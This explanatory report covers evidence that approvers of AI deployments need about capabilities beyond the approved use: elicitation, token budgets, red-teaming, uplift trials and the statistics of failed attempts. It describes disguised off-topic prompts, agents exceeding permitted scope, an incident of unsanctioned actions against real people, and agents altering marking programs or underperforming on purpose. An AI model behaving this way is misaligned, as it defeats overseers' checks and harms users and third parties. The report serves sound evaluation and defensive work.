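# Approving an AI deployment: the evidence to require about what a system can do beyond its approved use

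## Why does the approved use not set the limit of what can happen?

Approving an AI deployment means deciding whether an organisation may use an AI system, and for which tasks, users and setting. These make up the approved use. Companies that build AI make this decision when they release a product, and hospitals, banks, ministries and shops make it when they start using a product that somebody else built. They usually have evidence about the approved use, such as how often the system gets the task right, how fast it works and what it costs. But most AI systems can do much more than their approved use requires, and this evidence reveals little about those other capabilities.

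In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, to talk about how AI for drug design might be used for harm. The firm's software, MegaSyn, proposed new molecules that might become medicines. It added points for the wanted biological effect and subtracted points for predicted toxicity, so the search moved towards molecules that looked both effective and harmless. The firm's researchers had used such methods for years without considering how someone might misuse them. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity earned points. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program then produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac,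 including known chemical weapons and many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than a notorious nerve agent.

Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published the episode in 2022 as a warning. They made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous or whether a chemist could produce them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what looked possible in theory. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, reasonably concludes that the demonstration showed how easily somebody could redirect the system, but not whether the particular structures were toxic. That narrower finding is still troubling for anyone who approves AI systems, because MegaSyn could have done well on every test of its approved task and still been redirected.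 Better toxicity prediction made the software both safer as a tool for medicine and more useful for designing poisons.

### An invented example, and the terms it needs

Few organisations design molecules, so this invented example is more ordinary. An electricity company wants an AI agent, which is a system that can take actions with software tools as well as answer in text. The approved use is to answer customers' questions about their bills, read their accounts, and issue refunds of up to 50 euros without staff involvement. Each customer may see only their own account. The company, known as the deployer, buys access to a general-purpose language model from a developer, instructs it to act as a billing assistant, and connects it to the customer database and the payment software.

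The *model* is the trained network, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter them. The *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, data, safeguards and users. The electricity company approves a system, but the model inside it may also draft contracts for a law firm and debug code for a games studio.

A *capability* is what a model or system can do when someone tries hard to make it do so. The model behind the billing agent can probably write a computer program, even though customers' questions about meter readings won't reveal this. A *propensity* is what it tends to do without being pushed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a tendency to hallucinate, that is, to state invented things as fact. A billing agent with this propensity might quote a tariff that does not exist. An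 *affordance* is something that the surroundings let the system do. The connection to the payment software is one, because without it the model could still explain how refunds work but could not move any money. A *safeguard* is anything that stops people or the system itself from using a capability for harm, such as trained refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. The 50-euro ceiling is a much weaker safeguard if it is only written in the instructions than if the payment software enforces it.

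These distinctions matter when someone has to interpret a good test result. Suppose that in a month of trials the billing agent never discloses one customer's account to another. Perhaps the database blocks such requests, and the result will hold as long as the database settings stay the same. Perhaps the model could retrieve the other account but does not tend to try, and a persuasive customer might quickly get it to do so. Or perhaps the testers never created a situation in which it might disclose an account. The trial record looks the same in all three cases, but an approver ought to treat them very differently.

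### Where staged approval comes from

Approval in stages predates AI, and one of its best-developed forms comes from military aviation. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force practised it. The Air Force founded its test centre in 1951, partly to reduce the rate of aircraft accidents. In developmental testing, engineers check an aircraft's components, their integration and the finished aircraft against the technical specification and the contract. In operational testing, which comes next, representative crews use the aircraft under conditions as close as possible to combat, and independent evaluators judge whether it can accomplish its mission. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. It enters service only after passing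 both, and the Air Force may take several more years to declare it fully operational.

Both gates measure performance at the planned job, which is reasonable for an aeroplane because its shape, engines and fuel limit what else it can do. The National Academies conclude, however, that the clean division between the two stages fails for AI. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions that were not in their training data, and they then behave in ways nobody anticipated. Developers also retrain the models, and each retrained model needs new tests. Testing therefore has to continue after the system enters service. This argument is about change over time, so it would apply even to a narrow system, such as one that only labels objects in photographs. General-purpose models raise a separate problem because they can do many different tasks.

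Safety engineers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for things like standing on a chair to reach a shelf, which the manufacturer knows people will do. The EU's AI Act applies the term to AI systems. It covers use outside the "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use that the provider has set, where such use may result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This widens the inquiry beyond the approved use, but only to misuses that someone foresees. A chair has few likely misuses, and generations of accidents have revealed them, but the list for a model that can discuss almost any subject has no obvious end. The staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals knew their software better than anyone, yet they did not think of its most alarming misuse until they were invited to a conference.

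Both traditions appear in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST (2023), a voluntary guide that many organisations use as a template. The framework uses an international standard's definition of validation, which ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". It also recommends that organisations anticipate the risks of using a system beyond its intended use before they make an initial "go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying it. After testing, they should decide again whether to proceed with deployment.

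Besides go and no-go, organisations often need a conditional approval, which holds only within named limits and for a named period, and lapses when named facts change. The electricity company, for example, might let its agent issue refunds of up to 50 euros for six months, with the approval ending early if the developer replaces the model. Whichever answer the company gives, it needs to know what it would be allowing, and a description of the task is a poor guide to what a general-purpose model can do.

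### A narrow instruction around a broad model

A conventional billing program contains code for billing, so its possible behaviour stays fairly close to its approved use. It cannot translate Portuguese unless someone wrote a routine for that. The developer of a general-purpose language model first trains it on an enormous variety of text, from which it acquires some law, chemistry, programming and small talk. The deployer then narrows it to a particular use, typically with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

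A system prompt does not change a model's weights, so whatever the model learned in training, about chemistry for example, is still there. The model computes each piece of its reply from all the text it is given, including both the company's instructions and the customer's messages. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority, which works much of the time, but this training creates a tendency, not a limit on what the model can do. A differently worded message may still bring out that knowledge.

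Deployers know that a system can do more than its approved use, so they add further safeguards. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes how this works at the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, whose help desk serves scientists submitting their results. Before the system searches its documents, a topic filter lets through questions about depositing structures, validation reports or data formats, and blocks sales pitches, job applications and spam. A system prompt then tells the model to admit when the documents it has found are insufficient. The filter is a language model that the system already uses for another step, given a different instruction. The designers therefore used one general model to restrict another, which shows that such safeguards are practical and that the models can do much more than the help desk uses them for.

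Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well instructions alone keep an assistant within its role. They used 21 narrow assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each combined a general model with a detailed system prompt that set out its role, what it could and could not discuss, and how to resist manipulation. The researchers first asked the assistants plainly worded exam questions from unrelated fields. They then had another model rewrite the questions to sound like the assistant's normal business without changing their content. In the same way, the billing agent could be sent a physics problem worded as a query about a meter.

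The results differ widely from model to model. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 99% of the off-topic questions, whether plain or disguised, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95%. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions but only 63% of the disguised ones. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.3, a model with published weights, refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, refusing 8% of the plain questions and 78% of the disguised ones. A model's result on one test is therefore not a reliable guide to its result on the other.

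The experiment matters for approval because an assistant can answer an exam question only if the knowledge is in the model, and the system prompt clearly had not removed it. The questions themselves were harmless, such as an algebra problem put to a bank's assistant. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures don't measure how well the models a company can buy today would do. The best models tested already did well, but even they still answered some questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.2% of disguised questions, and at that rate a service that received 100,000 of them would answer about 800.

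Lei and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, a reminder after each user message to disregard the text above and focus on the system prompt. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%. But with the same reminder, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of legitimate questions, down from 97%. Wording can therefore shift a model's propensities a long way, sometimes too far, without changing its capabilities.

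Good instructions can do even more for agents, which act as well as talk. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 requests each. Under the original wording, 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the requests were rerun with an explicit statement of scope, none did. A company can therefore prevent many accidents by writing down precisely what its agent may change. However, most of those tasks had a solution inside the permitted scope, since two of the three agents reached the correct end state in 94% and 99% of their reruns. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on security tasks with no permitted solution. The models crossed the stated limit in 13% to 66% of runs, though the researchers treat these figures as provisional and as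 an upper bound.

The billing agent could face that kind of pressure on any working day. If the company owes a customer 80 euros and the agent can pay at most 50 per refund, it should call a colleague, but issuing two refunds of 40 euros would be faster. The company should not rely on the agent's habits to prevent that.

### Copied, connected, redirected

People can take a system beyond its approved use in three main ways. They may copy it, so that it runs on other computers under other people's control. They may connect it to tools, data or other systems that the approver did not consider. Or they may redirect it to a purpose that the approver did not have in mind. MegaSyn was only redirected. Its makers kept the software on the firm's own machines and gave it no new tools, but changed what it searched for.

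The European Commission's 2025 *Safety & Security Chapter* covers much the same ground. It is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of large-scale risk: fourteen capabilities, ten propensities and, in Appendix 1.3.3, thirteen affordances and other features of a model or its surroundings. These thirteen cover copying, connection and redirection, though the appendix does not group them that way.

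| Change | Risk sources in Appendix 1.3.3 | What it might mean for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Release and distribution strategies; vulnerability to leakage or theft of the model | Someone runs the same model at home, without the company's filter or its refund ceiling |
| Connected | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; interactions with other AI | The company lets the agent send e-mail, or a customer's own AI agent starts to bargain with it |
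| Redirected | Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails; number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors; inappropriate use | A fraudster coaxes the agent into revealing when a household is away |

Several other entries make these changes more serious. Scalability, for instance, lets one person run many copies in parallel, which multiplies what a single copy can do. The level of human oversight affects how soon anybody notices a new connection or purpose. The changes can also be combined, as when a thief copies a model, removes its refusals and attaches whatever tools he likes.

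The electricity company has no duties under this chapter. The experts who drafted it assumed that it would bind only about 5 to 15 developers, and it applies to models rather than to the systems that deployers build from them, although it asks developers to consider the other software that a model may be built into. The company can still use the appendix as a checklist, and the glossary's definition of "model" is also useful. When developers assess risk, the word generally covers all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A developer who follows the Code therefore has to examine what the model can do without its refusals and filters. The electricity company has bought a single version with the safeguards switched on, and its own trials will mostly show how that version behaves.

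## How do testers find out what a system can do outside its approved task?

To find out what an AI model can do beyond its approved use, testers remove safeguards, add tools, allow more time and coach the model towards success, because a determined misuser might do the same. This coaching is known as elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs it as a series of experiments, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the aim as unlocking or enhancing abilities that are latent in a trained model. Testers who do too little of it, which is known as under-elicitation, will underestimate what the model can do.

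### Choosing a harm, and a task that stands in for it

Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice begin with a list of possible harms. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, tells them to base the list on past incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and general research such as literature reviews. Every list must include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of whole populations or of powerful decision-makers. The developer then writes scenarios for each risk, using its own judgement about their number and detail.

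A worry such as "fraud" is too vague to test, so testers turn it into a specific scenario. For the model behind the billing agent, the scenario might be that a swindler with some programming skill obtains a list of electricity customers, has the model write to each of them about their own tariff, and collects the payments. The testers then know to check whether the model can write a convincing letter, sort a large set of records and work unattended for days.

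Testers cannot let a system defraud anyone, so they choose tasks that stand in for the harm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, advises testers to define beforehand what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. It also advises them to record whether a test measures the ability directly or only something related to it. For hacking, a common stand-in is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range, which simulates a network, is closer to a real attack. AISI's range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

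Stand-ins can mislead if their questions were in the model's training data, or are so easy that every good model gets them right. The International Network also warns that automatic marking leads testers to favour abilities that a machine can mark. In the case of the swindler's letters, for example, a program can check whether the model found a hidden text but not whether a pensioner would have paid.

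### Helping the model to succeed

Testers need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If a model refuses a task, the marking software normally records a failure, so the score reflects refusals as well as ability. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. Where one exists, the European Commission's Code requires the developer to give the test team suitable access to it. Separate tests check whether the safeguards work.

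Removing safeguards makes testing more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. The agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers therefore need to contain the system, even though containment may remove tools it would have outside the test environment.

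Testers then make additions to the system. The simplest is a better prompt, such as one that tells the model to break a problem into parts. Testers can also supply tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a *scaffold*, supporting software that passes the result of each action back to the model and lets it decide what to do next. A model that may get a long calculation wrong in one attempt can use a programming tool and a scaffold to write a short program, run it, read the error message and try again. AISI also lists generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model's weights, through a little more training on examples of the task testers want it to perform.

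Coaching can also push an estimate too high. If testers adjust their instructions until the model passes a particular set of 50 questions, they may have fitted the instructions to those questions. The International Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate groups. Testers explore with the first group, typically two to five tasks, then tune their methods on 70% to 80% of the tasks. They keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final measurement and don't look at them until they have finished tuning.

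Models give different answers to the same question, so testers run each task several times. How they combine the results depends on what they want to know. A customer needs the billing agent to be right every time, but a fraudster who can keep trying may need it to succeed only once. One success in five attempts would therefore be worrying in the fraud scenario, even though the same rate would be poor for the approved use.

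### Baselines and transcripts

A score of 10% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. Testers therefore give the tasks to human experts, or to novices if the scenario involves them. They can also compare the model with an earlier one whose real-world effects they already know. AISI measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need, and its "80% time horizon" is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

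Testers then have to read the transcript, which records the instructions, the model's messages, its use of tools and the replies it received. Transcripts often show that a model failed for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several testing organisations. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools frequently raised performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Some models refused openly and others stopped working without explanation, and the scoring counted both as failures.

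Kirgis and colleagues' own case study, which is similar to the billing agent case, uses τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test in which a program plays the passenger. When they read the transcripts, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered leading agents' scores. The measured rate of success on all five of five attempts was too low by nearly 50%.

Reading transcripts can also reveal that a score is too high. Agents have looked up the answers on blogs, copied solutions from a later version of the same software project, and altered the marking program so that it reported success. AISI staff therefore review transcripts by hand before they publish capability results. The examples Kirgis and colleagues gathered show what can go wrong but not how often. Still, errors of this size in well-known tests are a good reason to distrust any score whose transcripts nobody has read.

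A large test produces far more transcripts than anyone can read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends selecting transcripts of runs that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results, suspiciously quick successes, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

### How much does the effort matter?

All this work is worth doing only if it changes the results by more than a point or two. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure its effect in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques for improving a trained model and sorted them into five groups: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Because the original studies used different tests, they converted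 each improvement into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*.

Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing *C*, and a technique then raises its score. If the developer would have needed an amount *C′* to reach the same score by training a bigger model without the technique, the gain is *C′/C*. For example, researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train as Toolformer, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

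"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and several matched an increase of more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Running the improved model sometimes cost no more than before and sometimes a hundred times as much. The review included no new experiments and expressed little confidence in any single estimate, and the models it covered are now very old. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so a tester today would not see the same gains by applying them again. The difference in cost still matters for approval, because far more organisations can improve a leading model than can train one.

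The recent evidence concerns computing time, which most tests limit by stopping a model after a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, raised those limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They drew on results from 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 and from seven sets of tasks. On the five sets outside cybersecurity, they tested six models and gave each one five attempts at every task. Within an attempt, a model could submit an answer, think again and submit another.

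| Test set | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
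| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More time does not help on every test. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit. The two software tests already had generous limits, so extending them could add little. The large gains also need careful interpretation, because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

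In cybersecurity, the usual limits hid much more capability. All ten models that took the capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that models solved about 8% of these exercises only after using 10 million tokens or more, and that none completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. An approver who saw only the 2-hour estimate would conclude that the model could manage tasks that take a person a couple of hours, when it could manage tasks that take more than a full working day.

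AISI offers a plausible explanation. In its cyber exercises, and in software tasks from the evaluation group METR, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would need, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long takes the agent five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most in a harm scenario. Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for its successor.

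McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model couldn't tell which one. A user in the same position might pick a wrong answer, and when the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most of the test sets. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Hackers usually get such feedback automatically, because an attack either opens the system or doesn't. Swindlers get it more slowly, and people who ask for medical advice may never get it.

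A capability score is incomplete without the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. Approvers should ask for these details because published documents may omit them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Listing the elicitation conditions in full was among the weaker areas of all three reports.

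### How hard the EU Code makes developers try

Testers can always add another tool or another million tokens, so they need a rule for when to stop. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's Code sets one for developers of the most advanced models. They must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. The appendix then gives two minimum requirements.

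One rule is that testers should have the same ability to draw out what a system can do as the misusers in the harm scenario. If the scenario involves a lone swindler, testers might allow a subscription, some ready-made software and a few weeks of work. A scenario about a state's hacking unit calls for skilled engineers and a large computing budget, plus serious fine-tuning if the developer plans to publish the weights. To follow the rule, testers have to write down whom they have in mind, a detail that is often missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a score of 75% to one developer's promise to match the resources of the relevant misusers, because the policy did not state what those resources were.

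The other requirement is to match the setting in which people will use the model, including its tools and scaffolds. Developers have to consider integrations they plan or are considering for the model, as well as those they know are in use for similar models if they "cannot exclude a similar use" of their own. For example, a developer might market a model for drafting letters but know that companies connect comparable models to payment software. Unless the developer can rule out that its customers will do the same, it has to test the model with payment tools.

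Testing only the approved use is too narrow to meet this requirement. How other organisations already use similar models is better evidence of how this one will be used next than one organisation's current plans. The electricity company's agent can read accounts and issue small refunds, so a trial confined to the approved use will include only those two tools. If billing agents elsewhere can also send e-mail and change a customer's bank details, a manager may well ask for the same later. Connecting the new tools would take an afternoon, and none of the original test results would cover them.

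A developer could fairly object that nobody can test every combination of tools, and that a customer who locks the tools down doesn't need such testing. The wording allows for this, because a developer that can actually exclude a use need not test it. But the approval then depends largely on the lock, so someone has to confirm that the lock exists and reconsider the approval if it changes.

The wording also has weaknesses. It covers only integrations the developer knows about, so it doesn't protect the first company to connect a model to something new. The Code also puts "and/or" between planned integrations and those already in use, which a hurried developer might read as permission to look at only one of them. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk.

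Appendix 3.4 lists what the test team needs for all this:

- **People.** The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. A doctorate, a published test method or three years of work in the field are examples of suitable qualifications.
- **Access.** Besides the version with the fewest safeguards, testers may need to see the model's internal activity, its raw outputs and its written reasoning.
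- **Information.** This covers the system prompt, relevant training data and the results of earlier tests.
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and most methods.
- **Computing and engineering.** The budget has to allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and somebody has to find and fix the bugs and refusals that lower a score artificially.

Four working weeks is not much time for a team to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. People not covered by the EU's rules can also treat a much shorter period as a warning sign. If a developer finished a model on Monday and released it on Friday with a report of no dangerous capabilities, the approver should ask when the testing took place.

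### Looking for abilities that nobody listed

Every step so far starts with a harm that somebody has thought of. MegaSyn would have passed such a process easily, because its makers had not listed toxic molecules as a possible harm. Open-ended testing tries to find harms that nobody has listed by letting testers explore the system without a fixed set of tasks.

Testers usually use red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries. Unlike a fixed set of questions, this lets them follow up an odd reply. The choice of people matters more than their number. A former fraud investigator, a meter technician and someone who has owed money to an electricity company would probably try quite different things on the billing agent. The International Network also lists "open-world evaluations" as an emerging field, but gives no procedure for them.

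Transcripts of ordinary tests are another good place to look. When an agent rewrites the marking program to give itself a pass, testers should throw out the score but record what happened, since the agent has shown that it can find and alter software it was supposed to leave alone, an ability that no item on the test measured.

Exploratory testing has no clear stopping point, and testers who find nothing may only have been unlucky or unimaginative. An approver can at least ask who did the testing, for how long, with which tools and on which version of the model.

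### A trial with people

A model may answer expert biology questions very well and still be of little help to a beginner at a laboratory bench. Uplift is the ability people gain from AI beyond what they could do without it. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which people are assigned at random to work with or without the AI.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. All participants took the same short course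 in using AI, then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, without protocols or teachers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The AI group could use the leading models of summer 2025: the GPT-4 series, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and the Gemini 2.5 models from Google. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available towards the end. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

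Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Some other results suggested that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit. The trial was also less able to detect a difference than planned, because the researchers had expected far more people to finish.

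Results were very different for work done at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a study of eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

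In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the laboratory trial by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their findings weaken the conclusion that AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill. For one of the core tasks, participants first had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the lab work was therefore perhaps 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

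The 41% may slightly overstate success at the bench, since people who chose well may also have worked more carefully there. But the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Nobody will know until someone runs one, but the 2025 result is no basis for approving a model released at the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

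### Which test for which question?

The laboratory sessions alone lasted twice as long as the 20 business days in the Code, and the results appeared about six months after the sessions ended. Testers can run a question set overnight. Approvers will mostly see the quicker kinds of evidence, and they need to know how strong a conclusion each kind can support.

| Kind of test | What a strong result shows | What it leaves open |
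|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model has the knowledge and can apply it on paper | Whether anyone could turn the answers into action |
| Agent task | The model can carry out a chain of actions with these tools and this budget | What it could do with other tools or more time, and how it would cope with real obstacles |
| Red-teaming | A particular unwanted behaviour is possible | How often it would happen, and what the red-teamers missed |
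| Uplift trial | People achieve more with the model than without it | What other people, or the same people with a newer model, could achieve |

The tests work best together. A low score on a well-run question set may make an expensive trial unnecessary, because a model that lacks the knowledge is unlikely to pass it on. A high score is much less conclusive. In the laboratory trial, models that did well on biology questions gave novices poor advice at a decisive step, partly because novices ask worse questions than the experts who write tests.

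The electricity company would learn most from two methods, neither of which needs a laboratory. The first is to run agent tasks in a copy of its payment software, with invented customers and the extra tools that similar companies already use. The second is a few days of red-teaming by people who know how billing fraud works. If a red-teamer gets an 80-euro refund out of the agent by asking for two refunds of 40 euros, the company can turn that conversation into an agent task and run it again whenever the developer changes the model.

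## When does a failed attempt show that a system cannot do something?

Suppose the red-teamers spend three days on the billing agent and never get it to pay an 80-euro refund in two parts. If they had succeeded once, the electricity company would know that the agent can do it. Their failure is much weaker evidence, because the agent may be unable to split a refund, it may do so in one conversation out of a thousand, or the red-teamers may never have thought of a story that would work. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, describes a fundamental asymmetry in which tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. Testers therefore have to infer what lies beyond a system's capability boundary, the line between what it can and cannot do.

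What testers can infer from a failed attempt depends on why the system failed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety eval" for a test of propensity, meaning whether the model did the right thing with a given input. If the model behind the billing agent declines 300 requests for a fraudulent letter, testers have learned about its propensity. If a helpful-only version tries 300 times and writes letters that would fool nobody, they have learned something about its capability. Anthropic points out that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built. A claim of inability also depends on the tests behind it.

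### What 300 failures rule out

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers who see no successes reject any value of *p* that would give that result a chance below 5%. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so this highest value is about 3/*n*.

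After 300 failures, testers therefore still can't rule out a success rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But at 1%, a million such requests to a deployed service would produce about 10,000 successes. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

Low success rates matter because people can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300.

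Both formulas assume that every attempt is a fresh draw from the same pool, which is often untrue of test sets. If testers run 10 prompts 30 times each, their 300 attempts include only 10 draws from the pool of prompts. Even if none of the 10 ever works, up to about a quarter of the prompts in the pool might still work, at the same level of confidence. Repeating a prompt can also be less dangerous than the formula suggests. Suppose 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do. Somebody who repeats one prompt 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while somebody who writes a new prompt each time has a 63% chance. Real fraudsters may do better than that, because they learn from each refusal and try things the testers did not think of.

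### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures treats them all alike, although some prompts come much closer to succeeding than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast how a model will behave when far more people use it than tested it. Because a model's answers vary, a prompt that it refused in one test might produce a forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by running the prompt many times. For one particular answer, they can calculate it with much less computation from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word in that answer.

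If people send *n* prompts once each, and the prompts have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ of eliciting a forbidden answer, the chance of at least one forbidden answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A few prompts with unusually high probabilities often account for much of this risk, and a larger deployment will include prompts with even higher ones. A forecast of the risk therefore depends on how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

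Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that −ln *Q*(*n*) often falls as a power of *n*, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

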